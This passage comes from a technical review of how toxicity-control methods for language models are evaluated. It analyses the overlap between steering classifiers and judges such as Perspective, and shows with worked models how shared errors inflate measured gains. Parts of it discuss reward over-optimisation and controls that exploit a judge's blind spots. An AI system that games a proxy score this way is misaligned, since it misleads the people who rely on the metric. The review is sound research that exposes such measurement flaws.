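If ε is one in 100 million and a text has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18, which corresponds to a 20% rise in perplexity. A filter could block practically every text about female actors and still look nearly harmless by this measure, so an evaluator would have to examine the filter's output.

Ratings of the output can also miss damage to the text, depending on how the study is designed. Welbl and colleagues' raters found nearly all texts comprehensible and grammatical under every intervention, and found PPLM's text slightly more consistent with the prompt than the untreated model's. But the raters scored texts one at a time on a three-point scale, and the researchers had already discarded PPLM's most repetitive output. Suau and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used side-by-side comparisons, which were probably more sensitive to moderate losses of quality.

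### How much do raters disagree?

Human ratings are noisy. Welbl and colleagues measured agreement among their raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.49 for the untreated model and 0.48 for all models together. They call this agreement fair and comparable to that in earlier studies of toxicity.

Disagreement among raters limits how well any judge can do. If 0.49 is roughly the reliability of one rater, the usual formula for averaging gives a reliability of 0.74 for the mean of three, and even a perfect judge would correlate with that mean at only about 0.86. Perspective's correlation of 0.49 on untreated text is well below this limit. Rater disagreement doesn't seem to explain the fall to 0.17 either, since adding the detoxified models' texts left alpha almost unchanged.

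Some of the disagreement arose because the instructions did not make clear to Welbl and colleagues' raters whether to count satire, neutral reports of violence, quotations of toxic remarks and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis as toxic. Of the seven people who rated a sentence about a man killed by a motorbike, three chose "not toxic", two "toxic" and two "not sure".

Recent papers also define toxicity differently. *CausalDetox* (2026) had people rate 60 outputs in random order without knowing which model wrote them, which helps protect against bias. Its instructions list hate speech, slurs, threats, harassment and demeaning language about identity groups, but not the ordinary rudeness that Perspective's definition includes. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which steers a model's activations, uses a language model as its judge and tells it to count profanity only when the text also attacks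 someone directly. Text that swears at nobody in particular could therefore be toxic under Perspective's definition and harmless under this judge's, even if both apply their definitions correctly. *CircuitSteer* also warns that two methods can lower toxicity equally when one merely makes the text evasive or incoherent.

*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) compares language-model judges with human preferences on the same texts, which are rewrites of toxic sentences rather than continuations. The human preferences cover only 60 English inputs and one text generator. The paper tested its other automatic scores on different sets of texts, so it can't show whether a language model or a conventional classifier is closer to human opinion.

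Samples of this size are common partly because annotating toxic text is unpleasant. When Welbl and colleagues surveyed their annotators, 62% said the task affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text, and about half of those said "much more".

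## Where do the steering signal and the judge overlap?

Much of the text that Perspective flags after detoxification is harmless, according to the human ratings above. A steering signal that makes the same mistakes will push the model away from harmless wording, and Perspective will score the change as lower toxicity. The number of mistakes two classifiers share depends on how closely they are related. The relationship ranges from a single classifier that both steers and judges to two classifiers that learn from different data but start from the same pretrained weights.

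### One classifier in both roles

TIDE, the method that adjusts the prompt's embeddings, is the clearest case. Write X for the embeddings and s(X) for Perspective's score of the continuation they produce. Saglam and Kalogerias add random noise U to the embeddings N times, let the model write a continuation each time, and estimate the direction in which toxicity rises fastest:

g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(s(X + μUᵢ) − s(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

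where μ sets the size of the noise. They then move X a fixed distance in the opposite direction and repeat the procedure until the score falls below 0.5. With GPT-2 Large, N is 8 and the challenging prompts take 3.17 rounds on average, so Perspective scores almost 30 continuations of a typical prompt before the test begins. At the low temperature of the main experiments (0.1), the model writes much the same text each time. The continuation that Perspective finally grades is probably close to one that it has already scored below 0.5.

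TIDE doesn't require this arrangement, because it can use any scorer that returns a number. In a supplementary test, Saglam and Kalogerias still steered with Perspective but judged the output with Detoxify.

Quark and PPO, the baselines that retrain the language model, also use Perspective both to steer the model and to judge its output. *Quark* has the model continue prompts from a training set of 85,000 and sorts the continuations into five groups by Perspective score. The model then learns to write text like each group's when that group's marker precedes the prompt. For the test, the researchers use the marker of the least toxic group.

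Quark and TIDE can both benefit from Perspective errors that recur across many texts, such as a harmless word that Perspective consistently scores too high. Only TIDE can also benefit from a one-off error in the score of a particular sentence, because Perspective doesn't score Quark's test continuations until the evaluation.

### The judge labels the steering data

A control can also learn from the judge's scores without calling the judge during generation. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) train GPT-2 Large by PPO, with Perspective supplying the reward. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, which predicts the finished text's reward from an unfinished text. Most developers discard the value model after training.

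Their method, PPO-MCTS, uses the value model to look ahead. Before it writes each token, it runs 20 simulations, each of which works as follows:

1. It follows the most promising branch of possible continuations to a point that it has not yet explored.
2. It asks the value model for the expected reward there.
3. It updates the average reward of every step on the path back.

The program then picks the next token according to how often the simulations passed through it. This lowered expected maximum toxicity to 0.124, from 0.188 with ordinary sampling from the same PPO-trained model. The value model is in effect an imitation of Perspective, although the search doesn't use Perspective itself. The model being steered also learned from Perspective's rewards, so the 0.188 already reflects the first kind of overlap.

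A steering signal that imitates the judge reproduces only some of the judge's errors. A sentiment experiment in the same paper suggests how much direct access to the judge can matter. The PPO-trained model wrote positive continuations of negative prompts 52.4% of the time. When Liu, Cohen and colleagues generated 50 candidates and used the value model to choose among them, the rate was 51.5%. When they used the classifier that supplied the rewards, it was 72.2%. That classifier was also the judge in the set-up they followed. Part of the gap may arise because value models are better at scoring unfinished text than finished text, and many of the texts the classifier chose may really have been more positive.

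DAPT, a baseline that continues a model's training on cleaner text, is less directly connected to the judge. For their comparison with DExperts, Liu and colleagues scored a large web corpus with Perspective and kept the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents, for training. Perspective's errors affected which documents the model learned from, but Perspective didn't score the model's own text during training.

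### The same human labels

RAD, DExperts and GeDi train their steering signals on Jigsaw comments labeled by humans. These signals can reproduce the raters' mistakes, as well as misleading patterns in the selection of comments, such as identity words appearing often in abusive ones. They won't necessarily reproduce mistakes that arose in Perspective's own network, such as its probable confusion of "spiciness" with a slur.

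Classifiers trained on Jigsaw labels seem to repeat some of Perspective's mistakes. For example, the BERT model that Chvasta and colleagues fine-tuned on Civil Comments was poor at recognising Perspective's false alarms as harmless. Overlap can also arise indirectly, when one reward model is trained to copy another. Troshin and colleagues trained one version of their faster RAD to reproduce the original reward model's scores, so that version learned from the Jigsaw labels through the original model.

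Perspective's full training set is unpublished, so the overlap is easier to document in the same papers' sentiment experiments. Deng and Raffel trained RAD's sentiment reward model partly on SST-2, a set of labelled film-review sentences, and judged the output with a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2. Liu and colleagues trained their sentiment experts on a version of the same dataset with five sentiment grades instead of two.

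### Shared weights, architecture or tokeniser

Two classifiers trained on different labels may still make similar mistakes if they started from the same pretrained model. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides an example, again for sentiment. Its reward came from a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained on one set of film reviews, and its judge was a DistilBERT model trained on another. If the pretrained model represents ironic praise much like sincere praise, both classifiers may wrongly label ironic text as positive.

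Tokenisers determine what a model receives as input, so two classifiers that split a misspelled insult into the same meaningless fragments may both miss it. A judge that processes individual bytes might detect it.

Little direct evidence shows how much this weakest form of overlap affects toxicity scores. Its effect is easier to see in fluency measures, where Qwen's text scored better when another Qwen model was the reference. The match is even closer in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), which fine-tunes four language models, including Llama 2 7B, on detoxified text and uses Llama 2 7B to calculate perplexity. This probably makes the fine-tuned Llama model's text look more fluent than that of the other three.

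### The main methods compared

The table classifies each method by its strongest overlap with the main judge. "Retrained" marks methods that change the language model's weights.

| Method | Steering signal | What the signal learned from | Main judge | Overlap | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE (2026) | Perspective, during generation | Jigsaw's largely unpublished labelled comments | Perspective | Same model | Detoxify |
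| Quark and PPO (2022, retrained) | Perspective, during training | Jigsaw's largely unpublished labelled comments | Perspective | Same model | People |
| PPO-MCTS (2023) | Value model | Rewards from Perspective for the model's own text | Perspective | Judge labelled the data | People |
| DAPT (2021 test, retrained) | Selection of training documents | Perspective's scores for web documents | Perspective | Judge labelled the data | People |
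| DExperts (2021) | Two small language models | Jigsaw comments with human labels | Perspective | Same annotation scheme | People |
| GeDi (2021 test) | One small language model in two modes | Jigsaw comments with human labels | Perspective | Same annotation scheme | People |
| Output filter of Welbl and colleagues (2021) | BERT classifier | Civil Comments with human labels | Perspective | Same annotation scheme | People |
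| RAD (2023) | GPT-2 Small reward model | 2 million Jigsaw comments with human labels | Perspective | Same annotation scheme | Detoxify, in the 2026 test by Saglam and Kalogerias |

Published results tables rarely mark these differences. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), which introduces a decoding-time control called LTLA, labels each method in its table as fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or one of several kinds of decoding, but lists the expected maximum toxicity of PPO (0.218) and DExperts (0.314) in the same column. PPO used Perspective as its reward and DExperts did not, so some of that gap may come from PPO's access to the judge. The table also mixes Perspective scores from different years, so PPLM (0.520) appears to make GPT-2 (0.385) more toxic.

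A second judge helps only if it is less closely related to the steering signal than the first. For TIDE, replacing Perspective with Detoxify as the judge is a clear improvement because the steering model no longer scores the text it steered, though Perspective and Detoxify still share Jigsaw's annotation scheme.

Switching the judge from Perspective to Detoxify may increase the overlap for RAD. One version of Detoxify was trained on the dataset that Deng and Raffel used for RAD's reward model. It is built on RoBERTa, which uses the same tokeniser as GPT-2, the basis of the reward model. Comparing TIDE and RAD under Detoxify is therefore fairer to RAD than comparing them under Perspective, but it may slightly favour RAD.

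### Is toxicity evaluation circular?

Hartmann and colleagues argue that reliance on Perspective made much of toxicity research circular. They describe a loop with three steps:

1. Researchers used Perspective's scores as training labels for toxicity datasets and for methods of controlling generation.
2. They evaluated the resulting models against Perspective's output, either directly or through benchmarks that Perspective had labelled.
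3. Perspective then graded the language models built from its own labels.

The argument also applies to language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter this data. If the filter wrongly removes African-American English, the model becomes worse at that dialect, and a toxicity score from Perspective will not show the loss. They conclude that Perspective's errors "become invisible at both ends" and that an instrument must be independent of whatever it evaluates.

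Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on comments they describe as "human-annotated", which they sorted by the share of annotators who had marked each one toxic. This contradicts Hartmann and colleagues, who name DExperts as a method trained on Perspective's labels. Liu and colleagues did use Perspective to judge the output, to select documents for the DAPT baseline, and to determine which prompts counted as non-toxic. DExperts has a weaker kind of overlap than Hartmann and colleagues claim, because its experts could learn the human raters' mistakes but had no Perspective scores to learn from.

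The argument still holds despite the error, because Quark, PPO-MCTS and DAPT were all trained using Perspective's scores and then evaluated with Perspective. But this overlap is less common among decoding-time controls than the choice of example suggests. Most of the decoding-time controls in the table were trained using human labels.

"Invisible" is also too strong a word for the literature as a whole, because most of the methods in the table had some human evaluation, though usually on a few hundred pairs of texts. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter their training data and to judge the output, but they still found its false alarms because they also used human raters. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search, and they did not measure how much the loop changes results.

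### Why shared accuracy is harmless and shared error is not

The obvious target for a control is the property that the evaluation will measure. Cao and colleagues make this case for training with Perspective as the reward, calling such rewards "the ultimate indicators of performance". Liu, Cohen and colleagues likewise treat Perspective's reward as the final objective. This is reasonable for a paper on optimisation, because testing whether tree search finds higher-reward text than ordinary sampling requires measuring the reward. Claiming that the text is also less toxic to readers requires another judge.

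The same gap affects Saglam and Kalogerias's claim that detoxification, at least among methods that steer through embeddings, "appears largely resolved by TIDE". Their results support this if the goal is a low Perspective score. Producing text that people find less toxic may depend mostly on improving the scorer, and they expect further gains to come from better objectives.

Two classifiers can also agree simply because both detect toxicity. Cao and colleagues report a result that supports this. They trained a model using only rewards from a language model prompted to pick out toxic passages. It scored better on Perspective during training than a model trained on Perspective's own scores, so a signal from a different source improved Perspective's scores. The comparison is confounded, however, because their design allows the prompt to include Perspective's score, and because rewards for particular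 passages are easier to learn from than one score for a whole text.

A small model makes the distinction exact. Let T be a text's true toxicity, for instance the average verdict of a very large number of careful readers. The steering signal gives the score T + e and the judge gives T + f, where e and f are errors that vary from text to text and are unrelated to T. Suppose that a control mildly favours texts with low steering scores, and that all these quantities are roughly normally distributed. Then

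measured reduction / true reduction = 1 + Cov(e, f) / Var(T)

Cov(e, f), the covariance of the errors, is positive when the two classifiers tend to err in the same direction on the same texts. If the errors are unrelated, it is zero, and on average the judge measures the true reduction. This holds no matter how closely the two scores agree, because T adds nothing to the inflation. The examples below set Var(T) to 1.

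| Steering signal and judge | Variance of each error | Correlation of errors | Correlation of scores | Measured / true reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two accurate classifiers, unrelated errors | 0.1 | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Two less accurate classifiers, related errors | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 1.36 |
| One accurate classifier in both roles | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1.10 |
| One less accurate classifier in both roles | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |

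In the first two rows, the classifiers agree equally well, but the judge's scores overstate the reduction by 36% in one and not at all in the other. A high correlation between a steering signal and a judge can't show whether the overlap is harmful. Only comparing both with human labels can show whether they make errors on the same texts, which is what makes the overlap harmful. Those labels should not come from the scheme behind both classifiers because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, agreement with benchmark labels that derive from Jigsaw's scheme shows only that a classifier follows that scheme.

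The third row shows that even complete overlap does limited damage when the classifier is accurate. An error that raises every text's score by the same amount has no effect in any row, because it cancels when the evaluator compares steered with unsteered text.

Evaluators can share a definition of toxicity without sharing errors, and a shared definition is usually desirable. Liu, Cohen and colleagues asked people to compare texts and choose the one that was "less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable", which closely follows Jigsaw's own wording. The raters were therefore judging the same quality as Perspective, but would not necessarily repeat its network's mistakes.

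## How much does overlap inflate a measured gain?

In a simple model with moderately noisy classifiers, a judge that shares errors with the steering signal overstates the reduction in toxicity by half. In published tests that score the same text with a second judge, some gains remain largely intact, but TIDE's lead over RAD on GPT-2 almost disappears.

### Choosing the best of 16 texts

The simplest control draws several continuations and keeps the one with the lowest steering score. Suppose that each text's scores are made up as follows:

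Steering score = T + c + e

Judge's score = T + c + f

T is the text's true toxicity. The shared error c might be a tendency to overrate the toxicity of words for minorities, while e is an error only the steering classifier makes and f is an error only the judge makes. All four are independent and normally distributed around zero. T has a variance of 1 and each error has a variance of 0.5. These figures are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

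With 16 texts to choose from, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The steering score has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The lowest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean, which puts the chosen text's steering score 2.50 below average.
2. When independent normal parts add up to an unusually low total, each part contributes on average in proportion to its variance. True toxicity accounts for half the variance, so it contributes 1.25 of the 2.50. The errors c and e contribute 0.62 each.
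3. The judge's score contains T and c but not e. Its own error f had no influence on the choice and averages zero. The judge therefore records a gain of 1.25 + 0.62 = 1.87.

The measured gain is 1.5 times the true gain. In general, the factor is 1 + Var(c)/Var(T), as in the previous section's formula. In this model, it does not depend on how many texts the control can choose from.

| Texts to choose from | Gain in steering score | Gain in judge's score | True gain | Excess recorded by the judge |
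|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 | 1.15 |

If the steering classifier is also the judge, the measured gain with 16 texts is the full 2.50, twice the true gain.

If overlap inflated every method's gain by 50%, the ranking of methods would not change, but the ranking can be wrong when methods overlap with the judge to different degrees. For example, a rival control might use a more accurate steering classifier, with a total error variance of 0.5, that shares no errors with the judge. When the rival chooses from 16 texts, its true gain and the judge's average measured gain are both 1.44. The rival removes more toxicity than the first control (1.44 against 1.25) but gets a worse score (1.44 against 1.87).

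### When stronger steering stops helping

In this model, true toxicity keeps falling no matter how strongly the control selects. Real classifiers also have blind spots, and strong selection picks out the texts that fall in them. Suppose one continuation in 1,000 has average toxicity but falls in a blind spot, so the steering classifier scores it lower than any ordinary text. The control will choose such a text whenever one is among the candidates.

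| Texts to choose from | Chance that at least one hits the blind spot | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

The true gain rises, peaks and then disappears, while the steering score keeps improving. A judge without the blind spot would detect this loss, but one that shares it would report the control's best results when the true gain had disappeared.

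*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this effect, known as over-optimisation. They used a large "gold" reward model to label training data for smaller proxy models, then optimised text against the proxies. The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The gold model defined quality in that experiment, so its errors did not matter. In a detoxification test, Perspective serves as the gold model, but it is only a proxy for what readers think. If a method also steers with Perspective, its results contain only proxy scores, so they cannot show whether readers' ratings would peak and then fall.

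RAD steers with a separate reward model, so its Perspective scores could improve and then worsen as a higher β gives that model more influence. The appendix to Saglam and Kalogerias shows a small reversal of this kind for GPT-2 Large on BOLD, a set of 23,679 prompts designed to measure bias. Mean toxicity fell from 0.042 without control to 0.023 at β = 100, then rose to 0.029 at β = 300 and 0.032 at β = 500. Perplexity rose from 5.17 to 9.39 between β = 100 and β = 500. With so many prompts, the rise in toxicity is unlikely to be chance, but all these scores are typical of harmless text. On the challenging prompts, where there was far more toxicity to remove, mean toxicity was still falling at β = 500.

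*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) describes a more extreme case. Its method, MuCoLa, starts with a sequence of random tokens and repeatedly adjusts all their numerical representations at once, to find text that is probable under the language model and that a classifier scores below a set limit. When Kumar and colleagues let the representations take any value, most of the solutions were garbled text. They fixed this by moving each representation to the nearest real token after every step. TIDE also adjusts the prompt's numerical representations without tying them to real tokens. But Perspective scores only the finished continuation, so TIDE cannot lower its score by giving it representations that match no word.

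Averaging several steering classifiers improves the control but doesn't make the evaluation more reliable, unless the classifiers have different errors. In the model above, a very large ensemble would cancel the errors that its members make alone but keep the error c that they share. With 16 texts, the true gain would rise from 1.25 to at most 1.44. A judge with the same shared error would then record 2.16, which is 1.5 times the true gain. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) similarly found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation without eliminating it, and that they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed.

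Language-model judges can share errors as well. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that such judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge or a related model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Neither paper tested toxicity controls, but they suggest that using a judge from a different developer reduces overlap without removing it.

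### Sentiment tests with several judges

Papers on sentiment control offer some of the clearest comparisons, because public sentiment classifiers trained on different data are easy to find. *Mix and Match* (2022) reports separate accuracies for the "internal" classifier that steers the text and for "external" classifiers downloaded for the evaluation. It calls high accuracy on the internal classifier "natural" and adds the external ones for a fairer comparison with other methods. For a task that changes how much agency a sentence expresses, it evaluates the output with a lexicon, which shares no neural network with the steering model.

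Kumar and colleagues went further by varying the training data of both the steering signal and the judge. They trained one version of MuCoLa's sentiment classifier on SST-2 film reviews and another on Yelp reviews of many kinds of business. Three classifiers then judged the output, one trained on SST-2, one on Yelp and one on 15 sentiment datasets. The figures are the percentage of 20-token continuations judged positive.

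| Method | Steering signal learned from | SST-2 judge | Yelp judge | Judge trained on 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | – | 46.7 | 47.7 | 61.3 |
| DExperts | SST-2 | 91.2 | 83.4 | 95.4 |
| MuCoLa | SST-2 | 84.6 | 77.5 | 88.0 |
| MuCoLa | Yelp | 83.0 | 83.6 | 83.0 |
| MuCoLa | both, as two constraints | 93.7 | 91.0 | 96.0 |
| MuCoLa | neither; GPT-2 with a prompt | 87.3 | 91.0 | 93.0 |

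Each MuCoLa version outscored the other on the judge that shared its training data. The SST-2 version scored 1.6 points higher on the SST-2 judge and 6.1 points lower on the Yelp judge, a swing of 7.7 points. If sharing a dataset raises scores equally on both judges, it adds about 4 points, half of that swing. MuCoLa's total improvement over GPT-2 was 30 to 38 points, so overlap explains only a small part of it, but enough to change which version appears better.

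The last row is a control because its steering signal was not fine-tuned on either dataset. Its output scored 3.7 points higher on the Yelp judge than on the SST-2 judge, while DExperts' output scored 7.8 points lower. The Yelp judge is therefore unlikely to be simply stricter. DExperts raised the share of positive text by 44.5 points when measured with the SST-2 judge, a quarter more than the 35.7 points measured with the Yelp judge.

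These estimates are rough because they rest on only 300 texts per method, with 20 continuations for each of 15 prompts. Kumar and colleagues consider the third judge the most reliable because it was trained on far more data, and it scores the SST-2 version 5 points higher. That judge may not be neutral, since its 15 training datasets may include reviews from the same sources. The same comparison isn't possible for their toxicity results, because they steered with a classifier trained on human-labelled comments and used only Perspective as the automatic judge.

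In their sentiment experiments, Liu, Cohen and colleagues used the same classifier to supply the reward and to judge the output. Measured by that classifier, tree search increased the share of texts with the desired sentiment from 52% to 87% when the target was positive and from 65% to 91% when it was negative. They also asked people which of two texts, one written with the search and one without, better matched the desired sentiment.

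The classifier's success rates and the human preferences can be compared as net leads. If a classifier labels every text as a success or a failure, the difference between two success rates equals the share of pairs in which only the first text succeeds minus the share in which only the second does. By the classifier's labels, the tree search has a net lead of 34 points for positive text and 26 for negative. People preferred the searched text by 49% to 27% for positive text and 47% to 29% for negative, net leads of 22 and 18 points. The classifier's leads are about one and a half times as large.

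Shared errors probably explain some of that gap, since the same classifier served as both reward and judge. Inconsistent human choices would also shrink the lead in the human comparisons, even if the classifier were perfectly accurate. People could also choose between two positive texts, while the classifier would give both the same label. The factor of 1.5 is therefore only loosely related to the factor in the model above, although the two look similar.

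People rated the searched text less toxic in 27% of pairs and the other text less toxic in 19%. Perspective's result was in the same direction, though the sizes of the two results are not comparable.

Direct access to the scoring model does not guarantee a higher score. A control can exploit a judge's errors only to the extent that its search method can find them. When Liu, Cohen and colleagues guided the tree search with the reward classifier instead of the value model, fewer texts reached the desired sentiment. The search has to evaluate unfinished text, which reward classifiers usually do poorly.

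### RAD with an open judge

Troshin and colleagues rescored their detoxification results with an open RoBERTa classifier and observed "the same relative results" as with Perspective. Their tables mostly support this, but also show how differently two judges can measure the same improvement. These are the results for the original RAD on GPT-2 Large, with 20 candidate tokens.

| β | Expected maximum toxicity, Perspective | Expected maximum toxicity, RoBERTa | Toxicity probability, Perspective | Toxicity probability, RoBERTa |
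|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.242 | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 0.184 | 0.118 | 1.4% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 0.149 | 0.072 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.027 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

RAD's toxicity falls steadily under both judges. At β = 100, RoBERTa's toxicity probability is ten times Perspective's, but its expected maximum is only half as high. This can happen if RoBERTa's scores are mostly near 0 or 1 while Perspective gives many harmless texts scores between 0.1 and 0.3. When scores are near 0 or 1, the expected maximum is close to the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, as it is for RoBERTa here (0.072 and 5.2%).

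A raw difference of 0.05 therefore means different things under the two judges. Between β = 10 and β = 300, expected maximum toxicity falls by 63% under Perspective and by 89% under RoBERTa. But toxicity probability falls slightly more under Perspective (99%) than under RoBERTa (95%), so we can't conclude that Perspective understates RAD's effect.

The ranking of RAD's three versions is stable at weak and moderate steering but changes when steering is strong. At β = 200, Perspective ranks the efficient version trained on Jigsaw labels first (0.113), the original second (0.115) and the efficient version trained on the original's scores last (0.117). RoBERTa reverses this order, with scores of 0.056, 0.039 and 0.038 respectively. Perspective's differences are too small to matter, but RoBERTa's are larger, and the version trained on labels also does worst at β = 300.

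Different overlap with the judge may not be the reason, because all three versions depend on the Jigsaw labels. The two judges may instead react differently to odd text, since at β = 200 the version trained on labels had a perplexity of 25, compared with about 15 for the others. The agreement at moderate steering is also weaker evidence if the RoBERTa classifier learned from Jigsaw comments too.

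### Three uses of Perspective in TIDE

TIDE poses the hardest test of all these problems, because Perspective affects its results at three points.

Saglam and Kalogerias first used Perspective in tuning, presumably to measure success. On GPT-2, they searched a grid of 126 combinations of noise size, number of noisy copies and step size, using about 100 RealToxicityPrompts openings on which the model's average toxicity exceeded 0.9. Many of these openings probably belong to the challenging subset used in the main test. Saglam and Kalogerias then rescaled the grid and searched again for each of the other models. They ran the rival methods at default settings, except RAD and SASA (another decoding-time control), for which they tried several values of β.

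Perspective also steers the text in the loop described earlier. After each step, TIDE pulls the prompt's embeddings back if they have moved too far from the original, and it stops after at most ten rounds. The altered embeddings still correspond to the original words on every prompt, so the method changes how the model continues the prompt without changing the visible prompt.

Finally, Perspective scores the result against the same 0.5 threshold that ends the loop. To illustrate the effect with the earlier model, suppose that half of all texts are truly toxic and that a control draws new texts until the steering score falls below the threshold. With the same variances as before, the shares of toxic text are as follows.

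| Measured by | Before control | After control |
|---|---|---|
| The steering classifier | 50% | 0% |
| A judge that shares the error c | 50% | 23% |
| A judge with unrelated errors of the same total size | 50% | 33% |
| True toxicity | 50% | 25% |

The control halves the amount of toxic text, but its own classifier flags none of the output. The stopping rule guarantees that result, however poor the classifier is. The table also shows that independent judges measure the average reduction correctly in this model but overstate how much toxic text remains, because their random errors push some harmless text over the threshold.

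TIDE's toxicity probability on GPT-2 Large is 0.3%, as expected from such a rule. RAD's is 4.6% at β = 100, although its expected maximum toxicity is lower than TIDE's (0.134 against 0.156). Even at β = 500, where RAD's expected maximum toxicity is only 0.062, its toxicity probability is 0.5%. RAD lowers scores in general but lets a few high-scoring texts through, while TIDE keeps working on exactly the prompts that would count as failures under Perspective.

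Unlike the illustration, TIDE stops after scoring one continuation and then generates the three that count. It also had no failures at a temperature of 1.0, where new continuations vary much more. Luck with individual sentences can't fully explain that result, but errors that recur across many sentences could.

The pattern is weaker on Llama 3.1-8B. TIDE's toxicity probability there is 6.0%, not far below RAD's 6.9% at β = 100, and its mean toxicity of 0.164 is higher than RAD's 0.150 at β = 75. The search averaged 3.15 rounds on Llama and 3.17 on GPT-2, so a shorter search doesn't explain the difference.

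### TIDE's lead under Detoxify

Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the same continuations with Detoxify and compared TIDE with RAD at the β that brought RAD's perplexity closest to TIDE's. The table shows expected maximum toxicity on the challenging prompts, alongside the Perspective figures from their full results.

| Model | RAD's β | TIDE, Perspective | RAD, Perspective | TIDE's lead | TIDE, Detoxify | RAD, Detoxify | TIDE's lead |
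|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.053 (25%) | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.007 (6%) |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 75 | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.010 (5%) | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.004 (3%) |
| Gemma 2-2B | 50 | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.055 (27%) | 0.112 | 0.145 | 0.033 (23%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.131 (48%) | 0.091 | 0.237 | 0.146 (62%) |

Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that "the gains transfer across scorers". This is convincing for the reduction compared with the uncontrolled models. They report that Detoxify and Perspective give the uncontrolled text comparable scores. If GPT-2's Detoxify score is also about 0.59, TIDE reduces it by roughly four-fifths, slightly more than it reduces the Perspective score.

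When the judge changes, TIDE's lead over RAD in raw points shrinks on three of the four models and grows on Qwen. Percentages are a better guide because the two judges use different scales. In percentage terms, the lead holds up on Gemma, grows on Qwen and was already small on Llama. GPT-2 is the only model where most of a substantial lead disappears.

The remaining leads on GPT-2 and Llama, 0.007 and 0.004 under Detoxify, may be due to chance. If the difference between the two methods varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error on an average over 1,199 prompts is about ±0.011, which is larger than either lead. The leads on Gemma and Qwen are well outside this margin, but the methods were not compared at exactly equal perplexity. On Gemma, TIDE had a higher perplexity than the RAD setting it beat (4.57 against 4.31), so it gained part of its lead by giving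 up some fluency. On Qwen, TIDE had the lower perplexity (4.20 against 4.41), which makes its lead there more impressive.

The loss on GPT-2 has at least two possible causes. TIDE's steering may have inflated its original lead by exploiting errors specific to Perspective. Detoxify may instead understate the new lead by favouring RAD, whose reward model was trained on the same kind of Jigsaw comments. Switching judges lowered RAD's score on GPT-2 by 42% and TIDE's by only 27%, which fits both explanations.

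Switching judges lowered RAD's score by only 14% at its weakest setting (β = 10, on Qwen), compared with 30% to 42% at the stronger settings on the other models. If Detoxify shares errors with RAD's reward model, the drop should be larger when steering is stronger. But this would also happen if Detoxify, like Troshin and colleagues' RoBERTa, gave clearly harmless text scores close to zero, because stronger steering produces more such text. The settings were also tested on different language models. Separating these explanations would require a judge trained on labels from outside Jigsaw's scheme, or human ratings of the same continuations.

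TIDE's lead may also vary because RAD's reward model handles some models' writing better than others'. Deng and Raffel built the reward model from GPT-2 Small, so it may suit GPT-2's text better than Qwen's, and TIDE's lead is by far the largest on Qwen under both judges.

The Detoxify comparison leaves out toxicity probability, the share of prompts with at least one score of 0.5 or more. TIDE's advantage is largest on this metric, and the stopping rule matters most there. The published average of each prompt's highest Detoxify score is 0.114, which gives a loose upper limit of 22.8% for that share. If Detoxify's scores lie mostly near 0 and 1, as those of Troshin and colleagues' RoBERTa seem to, the share would be closer to 10%, about thirty times the 0.3% measured with Perspective on the same text. Counting these prompts in the existing Detoxify results would show whether TIDE's failure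 rate is also near zero under Detoxify.

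## How far do reported gains depend on prompts and sampling?

With RAD at β = 100, GPT-2 Large produced a toxic continuation for 0.5% of prompts in one published test and 22.6% in another. Both tests used 25 continuations per prompt from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), but the first used the non-toxic 10K subset and the second used the challenging subset. Temperature, the number of samples and the base model can change a reported gain just as much.

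### Where the prompts come from

Gehman and colleagues took their prompts from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data made up of web pages linked from Reddit. They built the dataset in five steps:

1. They split the pages into sentences and kept those of 64 to 1,024 characters.
2. They scored the sentences with Perspective and took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale.
3. They removed text that was not in English.
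4. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and dropped prompts of more than 128 words.
5. They scored the two halves separately.

This gave 21,744 toxic prompts, with scores of 0.5 or more, and 77,272 non-toxic ones. A typical prompt is about 12 tokens long.

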